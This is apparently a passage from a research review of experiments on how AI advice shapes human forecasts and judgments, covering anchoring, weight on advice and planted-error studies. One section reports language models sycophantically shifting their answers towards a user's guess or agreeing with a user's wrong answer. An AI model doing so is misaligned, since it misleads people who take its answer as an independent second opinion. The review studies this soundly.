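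Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or exceeded the market, but their average of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5, though the confidence interval of 3.5 to 4.1 is compatible with a tie. Polymarket's prices are public, so a forecaster could also score near 3.5 by looking them up, without any reasoning. Ming also did not fix the timing of forecasts relative to the market, and someone who forecasts later has seen more news. Ming plans to change this in a larger replication.

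The Automators' score is also puzzling. If they had copied the model's answers, they should have scored about as well as the model, but they scored 10.4, worse than even the weakest model's 7.1. Either they changed the answers more than the name "Automators" suggests, or they got worse answers from the models than Ming did.

Ming attributes the Cyborgs' success to curiosity, intellectual humility and skill at seeing other perspectives. They averaged 6.5 on humility, against 4.4 for other people with a model, a difference so large relative to the spread of scores that the groups would barely overlap. Ming acknowledges that having nine people and little variation within groups can make such differences look much stronger than they are. Across everyone with a model, skill at seeing other perspectives was much more weakly related to accuracy (r = −0.32), and curiosity and humility had no statistically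 significant relationship with it.

Another 30 people worked with a small model that Ming had retrained to withhold answers and ask questions that prompt reasoning. Nine of the 30 (30%) became Cyborgs, compared with nine of 42 (21%) in the main study, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who would otherwise have copied the model now scored 14.9, about the same as those with no model. Users rated their satisfaction at one or two out of ten. Withholding answers may prevent people from copying errors, but it also prevents them from copying correct answers, which matters when the model forecasts better than they do.

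### Adding people to a stronger forecaster

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether human judgment improves on a strong model's predictions. In autumn 2025 they took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had language models predict which would raise more. Each model compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among them, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

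The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 0.74 correlation with the money eventually raised and put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 and put 67% of pairs in the right order. The managers' combined ranking had a correlation of only 0.19, though they were good at spotting the big winners. Their top five picks raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's raised 50%.

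When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation fell to 0.67. They call such combinations human–AI teams, but they merged two finished rankings, and no one in the study worked with a model. They say the result does not rule out gains from people and models working together. By the standard formula for averaging correlated scores, the combined ranking would have beaten Gemini's only if the investor's and Gemini's rankings had correlated at less than about 0.3.

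The "best model" is also a demanding comparison because the researchers could identify it only after the money came in. The models averaged about 0.51, not far above the best investor. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings correlated only 0.54 with their rankings in the first test, so a company choosing a single model in advance might well have chosen a worse one.

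*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* had 348 participants judge startups, and varied their access to a language model and the time pressure they were under. Using the model changed how participants thought about the problem but did not significantly improve their predictions. Together with the Auckland results, this suggests that access to a model does not reliably make people as accurate as the model.

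*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a machine's bias can enter a joint forecast. In April 2023, researchers and trading algorithms bought and sold contracts on whether 30 published claims from six fields would hold up when the original study was repeated. The final price served as the probability that a claim would hold up. The algorithms, which were not language models, had learned from the results of 402 earlier replications, using features such as a paper's statistics and where it was published.

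When the algorithms traded alone, they priced every claim between 0.61 and 0.76, in effect predicting that all 30 would replicate. Only 17 did. For one psychology claim that did not replicate, the price was 0.17 when only people traded, 0.71 when only algorithms traded and 0.57 when they traded together. The algorithms' high prices seem to have overridden a correct human judgment, perhaps partly because each algorithm had $500 to spend and each person had $25. For a sociology claim that did replicate, however, the price was 0.23 when only people traded and 0.77 in the joint market.

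Chakravorti and colleagues' results are less favourable to joint markets than their conclusion, which is that these markets consistently match or beat the alternatives. In the three fields where they tested all three kinds of market, the average gap between price and outcome was 0.44 for people alone, 0.45 for joint markets and 0.48 for algorithms. Pricing every claim at 0.50 would give a gap of 0.50. People alone were clearly best in psychology, joint markets were best in sociology, and people alone and joint markets practically tied in economics. With five claims per field, one surprising replication result can change the order.

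### Analysts at work

Professional forecasters face deadlines that experiments rarely reproduce. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared financial analysts' reports that cited the data company FactSet with reports that did not, before and after December 2023, when FactSet added a language-model tool to its platform at no extra cost. The sample contained 46,853 pairs of reports and firms. After the change, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and were more likely to appear soon after earnings announcements, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to those in other reports.

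The loss was concentrated among analysts with complicated portfolios, small teams or several forecasts to revise on the same day, and was weak or absent among those with lighter workloads. Xue and colleagues also trained a statistical program to predict earnings from the same reports and company data, and its accuracy did not fall. They infer that the analysts received more information than they could process, not worse information. This is plausible, but a program can learn to discount an unreliable source, so some of the new material may still have been wrong.

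FactSet's change was not a randomised trial, and Xue and colleagues could see only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether the analyst had used the new tool. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so those reports may have come from a different mix of analysts after the change. The researchers found no similar shift for reports citing Bloomberg and two other data companies, which makes an industry-wide change a less likely explanation. Their results suggest that when a tool supplies more claims, a busy analyst has less time to check each one, a problem that experiments with six questions and no deadline would miss.

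### The missing trials with current models

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no randomised trial of people forecasting events with a current model. Xu and colleagues' August 2026 survey still cites the 2023 experiment and Ming's pilot on the effects of a model's help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* analyses platform records, and it describes an experiment that gives AI help to only some forecasters as stronger evidence.

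The age of the evidence matters because GPT-4 was a poor forecaster when it came out. Schoenegger and Park entered it in an earlier forecasting tournament, where it did not significantly beat uninformed guessing. Current models rival the best human forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues expected something like this and compared it with chess, where people could usefully improve on a computer's play for only about a decade before the computer was better alone. People have more reason to follow a stronger model closely, so the 2023 results may understate how much an individual now gains. If people do follow it more closely, they will also share more of its remaining errors.

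A control group without AI is also harder to arrange than it was in 2023. Csaszar and colleagues recorded managers' keystrokes and pasting, and hid instructions in the project descriptions that would make a chatbot use telltale words. They kept 346 of 368 managers after removing those who seemed to have used AI or who failed other checks. The three investors worked from paper while the researchers watched them on video.

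## Experiments on anchoring to a model's number

Even if people in the large 2023 forecasting experiment had recorded a forecast before they opened the chat, any shift towards the assistant's numbers could have come from either anchoring or learning.

### Separating anchoring from learning

One solution is to show people a number that carries no information. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune land on 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates. The wheel's number had no bearing on the answer, so the whole difference was anchoring.

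Advice is harder to test because it is supposed to be informative. Researchers can still give one randomly assigned group a high number and another a low one, with the same label and the same average accuracy. The difference between the groups shows how much the number affected people's judgments. To find out whether people relied on the number too much, researchers have to compare the weight people gave it with the weight its accuracy justified.

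Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, ran such a test on forecasts. In the days before the 2024 Olympic Games, 273 people gave the probability that a team would win its match in football, handball or field hockey. For some matches, they first saw a probability labelled as an AI's or an expert's. The researchers had derived all these probabilities from betting odds and randomly shifted them up or down, so the high and low versions differed by about 15 points. Forecasts were 4.75 points higher when people saw the high version than when they saw the low one, which implies an average weight of about 0.32 on the number shown. The AI label had slightly more influence than the expert label, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.156).

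A weight of 0.32 was probably too low, because the displayed numbers were seven or eight points away from a realistic estimate, whereas people's forecasts for the same match typically varied by about 16 points. Yet people who said afterwards that neither source had helped them still moved by 2.7 of the 15 points. If they thought the numbers were worthless, they had no reason to move. A group can therefore use advice too little on average while some of its members are anchored by it.

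No AI system produced these forecasts. An earlier experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, did use ChatGPT's real output. Participants read its advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued both sides in answer to differently worded versions of the same question, so its advice carried little information, but it still influenced people's judgments. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was. The experiment concerned moral judgments, which have no correct value for measuring error.

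### Computing the weight

When people record an estimate before and after they see the advice, the weight on advice is:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20, sees 60 and settles on 36 has a weight of 16/40, or 0.4. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. In that case, someone who keeps the same number may have trusted the advice completely or ignored it. When the gap between the first estimate and the advice is small, a slight change of mind can produce a very large weight.

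Some researchers cut off values below 0 and above 1. Others use a normalised version, which divides the distance from the first estimate to the final one by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. This version always lies between 0 and 1, but it does not show the direction of the change.

| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight on advice | Normalised version |
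|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 60 | 10 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 60 | 70 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 58 | 60 | 66 | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | undefined | 0.50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | undefined | undefined |

In the second row, the person moved away from the advice, but the normalised version still gives a positive weight. If researchers drop the cases in the last row, they lose the ones in which the person and the model may be making the same mistake.

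Asking people for a first estimate can also change the result. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the average weight people usually give to advice at 0.3, and Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, give anchoring on one's own first estimate as one possible reason that people use advice too little. Decide-first methods may therefore replace anchoring on the model's number with anchoring on one's own.

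### Pathologists and a cell-counting program

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured these weights among experts doing a task from their daily work. They asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task on the same images, this time with a prediction from an AI system. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI's errors were real. It was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

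With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The mean normalised weight on advice was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues also regressed the final estimate on the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction, which had weights of 0.55 and 0.44. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

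Average accuracy improved, but yes-or-no decisions based on the estimates did not. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate was correctly above or below that threshold. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), the expert's first estimate was on the correct side, but the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were both on the wrong side. In 29 cases, the expert changed from wrong to right when the AI was also right. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points. That difference is uncertain because there were only 19 cases in each condition.

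Excluding ties, the AI's number was closer to the truth in 297 cases and the expert's first estimate in 234, so a weight of around one half on the AI's number was roughly right. The size of the weights therefore does not show anchoring, although Rosbach and colleagues interpret them as a moderate anchoring effect.

It is also unclear how much of the movement the AI caused, because no group estimated the images twice without it. People often give a different answer when they look at an image again after two weeks, and the normalised measure counts any change as some movement towards the AI. The regression has a similar problem. The expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction are both imperfect estimates of the same true percentage, so together they predict the expert's second estimate better than the first does alone. If an expert's errors were entirely new each time and about as large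 as the AI's, the regression would give the two numbers roughly equal weights even if the expert had never seen the AI's prediction. Experts probably repeat some of their errors on an image, which suggests that the AI did have an effect, but the study cannot show how large it was.

The same problem affects two of the more interesting results. The AI's regression weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. This could mean that the experts could partly tell good advice from bad, but an expert whose first estimate was far off would tend to do better on a second attempt even without advice, and so end up closer to an accurate AI prediction. Hurried first estimates are also less reliable, which would lower their weight in the regression even if time pressure did not make people trust the AI more.

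The adviser was a cell-counting image-analysis program, not a language model. It marked the cells it had found, so the experts could compare its number with the evidence. The ministry analyst has no such evidence for a 35% chance that a ceasefire breaks down, and the chatbot's number comes with persuasive prose. The weight of 0.44 is therefore a poor guide to how people treat chatbots. An experiment with any adviser needs a group that re-estimates without its help. The possible effect of time pressure fits the earlier finding that busy financial analysts did worse with a new AI tool.

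### When a model returns the user's guess

Numbers in a prompt can also shift a language model's answer. Suppose the analyst writes, "I think there's a 15% chance that the ceasefire breaks down. What do you think?" A model that would otherwise have answered 35% moves 30% of the way towards the guess and answers 29%. The disagreement shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the analyst may take this as partial support from an independent source. The guess happens to be sound here and improves the model's answer, but the closer agreement is still not new evidence.

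The effect also means that the model corrects less of a person's error. Someone who gives the model's answer a weight of 0.4 normally keeps 60% of their own error. If the model's answer has moved 30% of the way towards the person's guess, they keep 72%, because the answer now contains part of their error.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on questions chosen because models were unlikely to know the answers. In one type of test, they asked, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then asked for the number. In another, they mentioned that a slot machine had stopped on 114 before asking what a pelican weighs. The number mentioned first clearly affected the answers to between 22% and 61% of the questions, depending on the model. The smallest model was affected most often, and the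 two that reason at length before answering were affected least often, at 22% and 25%.

Results for newer models vary even more. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) showed models numbers that were 1.5 times too high or too low and told them the numbers came from an unrelated random-number generator. On a scale where 0 means the number has no effect on the answer and 1 means the answer moves as much as the number does, the small Qwen3-8B scored 0.946 and the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.039. The numbers also had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on average.

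The low scores may partly reflect what the models already knew. Jhang took 30 of the 50 questions from Huang and colleagues' set, and a preliminary check showed that GPT-6.1 Sol knew too many of the answers for a proper test. A model can ignore a random number if it knows the answer, such as how many fjords Norway has, but no model knows whether a ceasefire will hold. Jhang also tested the effect of an adviser's opinion, which is more like an analyst's guess than a random number is. Models judged which of two everyday options was better for a person. All six configurations shifted their probabilities by more than five points towards the option a well-informed adviser chose, while arbitrary labels often had little effect.

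Anchoring scores also depend on how researchers ask the question. Jhang had models give five weighted estimates instead of one, which reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.197. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, combined nine models with different instructions, questions, distances between the numbers, ways of presenting them and rules for outliers. The 2,430 set-ups gave scores from below zero, where answers moved away from the number, to above one. A researcher could support almost any conclusion by choosing among reasonable set-ups. Differences in set-up may help explain why, according to Jhang's review, two teams found less anchoring in reasoning models while a third found that it persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the number.

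The evidence is more consistent when the wrong answer comes from the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to side with its user sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families (range 46.6% to 95.1%). *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested newer models on probability problems and found that misleading suggestions reduced the accuracy of every configuration. Some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to wrong answers that came with a plausible justification. An analyst who explains a guess may therefore get less independent advice than one who gives only the number.

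Some of this movement is reasonable. *BASIL* (2025) treats the user's belief as evidence, which a sensible adviser should take into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the same wrong answer to the user, a neutral third party, an expert or a reference work, so that researchers can separate deference to the user from trust in any source. The distinction matters less to the analyst, because an answer that has moved towards the analyst's guess is no longer a second opinion, whatever the cause. The simplest precaution is to record the guess outside the chat.

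### Biases over repeated use

People may also learn a model's bias over many exchanges and then apply it to new cases. Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad than happy, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labeled the sets "sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's and could then change their own. The share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these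 first answers before seeing the classifier's answer to the same set, so they were not simply copying it.

The bias grew less, or not at all, under other conditions:

| Whose answers people saw | What the researchers told them | "Sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's | An AI | 51% in the first block, 61% in the last |
| The classifier's | Another person | 51% in the first block, 55% in the last |
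| Other people's | An AI | 49% in the first block, 55% in the last |
| Other people's | Another person | 51% on average, with no significant change |

Both the source of the answers and the label therefore mattered. When their partner disagreed, people changed their answer 33% of the time if the partner was an AI labelled as an AI, and 11% of the time if the partner was a person labelled as a person. People with no partner changed their answer 4% of the time. The pathology study lacked this kind of comparison.

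The classifier exaggerated the original bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a bias of three percentage points, its bias stayed at three. It classified every set as sad when they trained it on random labels with the same bias. If the data are too noisy to separate the cases, a classifier can reduce its errors by always choosing the more common answer.

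In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. They worked with three simple programs: one was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one was wrong by just as much but in either direction. The average bias in people's own estimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the consistently high program, but did not change significantly with the one that erred in both directions. With the correct program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-up experiments with a single program, both the bias and the improvement grew over five blocks. People thought the biased program had influenced them less than the correct one, although the measured influence was about the same.

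A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. People picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing its pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, and 38% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

Small biases grew mainly at one step, when the classifier turned a bias of 3 points into one of 15. People who worked with the classifier moved towards its level of bias without passing it. In the dot experiment, participants picked up only a fraction of a much larger bias. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they did not retrain the classifier on the answers of the people it had influenced, so these experiments cover only one round of the feedback loop. The experiments also do not establish how long the learned bias lasts.

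None of the systems was a language model, and participants had little chance to look anything up. But in the first two experiments, participants' answers became biased even though they always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Similarly, an analyst who has used the same chatbot for months may make a first estimate that already contains some of its bias.

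## Experiments with planted errors: how often people accept false output

A wrong number can pull someone's estimate part of the way towards it, but people usually either accept or reject a false statement. To measure how often they accept one, experimenters secretly plant errors in some of an AI system's outputs and leave the rest correct. They have to compare responses to both, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error but also reject every correct answer. A group working without the AI is useful too, since people make plenty of mistakes on their own.

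Experimenters can write the wrong output themselves, instruct a model to give wrong answers, or pick questions that a model gets wrong anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier examples, from simulated advice on solving mazes to real models' confident mistakes on trivia questions.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

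Each puzzle had a GPT-4o chatbot beside it that people could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation either way.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The others solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right, 25 points more than the group without one, and 31.5% when it was wrong, 14 points less (the paper's summary gives 15). These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

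The acceptance rates cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, just over half of the total. On those, people followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people followed it about 42% of the time. Even that figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without help. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, the 14-point loss equals about 27 right answers lost for every 100 wrong answers people saw. They accepted about 80 of those 100, and would probably have been wrong on most of those 80 anyway.

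Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 out of 100, and those who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each puzzle, confidence was about equally high whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They classify every accepted wrong answer as surrender, which is too broad because the experiments did not measure how much people thought about their answers. Their count would include someone who worked on the puzzle and fell for the same tempting error, or who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

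### Time limits, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Everyone in these two experiments also solved one randomly placed puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

| Group | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average with the chatbot |
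|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | – | – | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | – | – | 38.9% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate but no more willing to accept wrong answers. Those who opened the chat followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. The limit made it harder for people to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Under time pressure, they rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, and in another 13.8% they rejected it but were still wrong. Some of them may have run out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. Older research is divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on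 automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less.

Pay and feedback led people to reject 42.3% of the wrong answers instead of 20.0%, again counting only puzzles on which they opened the chat. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% instead of 87.6%, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious.

Pay and feedback raised accuracy by 15 points on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 22 points on puzzles without the chatbot. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary group and 19 in the group with pay and feedback. The second group caught more of the chatbot's errors, but its accuracy fell further because its members would have solved more puzzles correctly on their own. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, because the same people received both.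 Analysts rarely get feedback this quickly, and the analyst at the ministry may never learn that the base rate was wrong.

The puzzles also differ from analysts' work in that people can solve them by reasoning alone, whereas an analyst has to look up whether a journal article exists. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were wrong far less often even on the hard factual test described earlier.

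### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. The puzzle experiments did not measure this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, because little online text mentions such details. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

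In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for the model's advice declined 6% and 3%. In the third, access to advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. In the fifth, people were shown the advice without asking for it, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%.

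The last three experiments also tested financial incentives. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third experiment, the incentives raised the share of correct answers among people with access to advice from 10% to 17%, and reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six. They still declined only 2% of the questions. In the fourth experiment, where participants saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, people with access to advice declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without access.

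The ministry analyst could have declined to give a figure and written that no reliable base rate exists for ceasefires of this kind. That would have been more useful to the minister than the 30%, but these results suggest that analysts are less likely to write it once a chatbot has given them a number.

### Physicians with partly falsified advice

A trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025) registered the design in advance, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

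Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three reviewers who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the physicians' reasoning. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, for evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly false advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses scored 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively. These averages include three cases on which both groups received the same kind of advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those cases, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. According to the medical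 digest NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the false advice probably lowered scores more among those who read it.

The course did not prevent this loss. It may have reduced it, but the trial cannot show that because every physician had taken the course. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show that partly false advice is worse than none. An earlier trial by a team at the same university suggests that it may not be worse. The Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) reports that 58 physicians in that trial averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. Scores from separate trials are not strictly comparable, but the 28-point gain from unaltered advice is twice the 14-point loss from falsifying half of it.

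*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial in which 72 trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, whose output again contained errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models, scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

### Checking figures from company reports

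*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with similar reports. They measured performance on seven figures, four of them wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer of an AI's errors when correcting takes extra effort, which is true but leaves out half of the result.

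Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The extra effort made the second group object less often, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took. If fewer of the figures had been wrong, objecting less often would have let fewer errors through and saved more correct figures.

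The type of error mattered much more:

| Error in the figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The ministry's 30% base rate resembles the last type, because people can catch the error only if they know what the figure should count. A lack of such knowledge also leads people to reject correct figures. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

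A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues suggest the bonus may have been too small or that people were already doing their best. They also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which had no meaningful effect on how people treated the later ones. But nobody told participants which figures were wrong, so some who saw three errors may not have realised it.

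### False material closer to analysts' work

Experiments that plant false facts or sources in the summaries analysts and researchers read are hard to find. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and a quarter of the ratings contained planted errors. If a low agreement score counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Experts could therefore miss small errors fairly easily, even when they can check a rating against the video.

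*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) used models' natural errors instead of planted ones. Over three rounds, evaluators judged answers from several chatbots on criteria such as logic, usefulness and whether the citations were real and relevant. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how an answer looked, and wrong answers passed as credible when they were well written and had plausible citations. Both the tasks and the scoring method changed in each round, so the results do not show which change made the evaluators rely more on appearance. They do suggest that natural errors can be hard to spot even for people whose job is to look for them.

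### Who accepts false output more often

In both large experiments that measured attitudes, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after opening the chat. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on a short test of reasoning ability had about a quarter of the odds. In the company-report experiment, people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion was bound to improve accuracy because four of the seven figures were wrong. The same people might do worse than others if only one figure in twenty were wrong.

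People who know a little about AI may be more likely to accept its errors than people who know nothing about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national-security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and that tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

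The evidence is mixed on whether professional experience protects people from accepting false output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that several studies finding strong automation bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The studies in which experts did something like their own job found much weaker bias or none. But the Pakistani physicians are a clear counterexample, as are the radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

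In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. They did much better than the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, but still misjudged more than half of those cases. Part of the gap between right and wrong suggestions comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, and measuring that part would require ratings made without suggestions.

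*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had seen several fabricated case citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. Seeing errors might teach people to check, or the cause may run the other way, since students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones. Students who reported none may have accepted some without noticing.

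### When accepting the output is reasonable

Trusting a source that is usually right is sensible, even though it means sometimes accepting a falsehood. Shaw and Nave grant this, and their data support it more strongly than their discussion suggests. In their first experiment, a chatbot that was wrong half the time still raised average accuracy from 46% to 51%. Accuracy rose 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell 14 points when it was wrong, so a chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would have raised average accuracy, assuming people followed it just as readily.

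Rejecting whatever looks wrong can also do more harm than good when errors are rare. The *EduPanel* experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. About a quarter of the ratings contained errors, so nearly 60% of the objections were justified. If only 5% of the ratings had been wrong, about 19% of the objections would have been justified at the same rates of objection. When suspicions are mistaken that often, it is better to check a source than to discard the answer.

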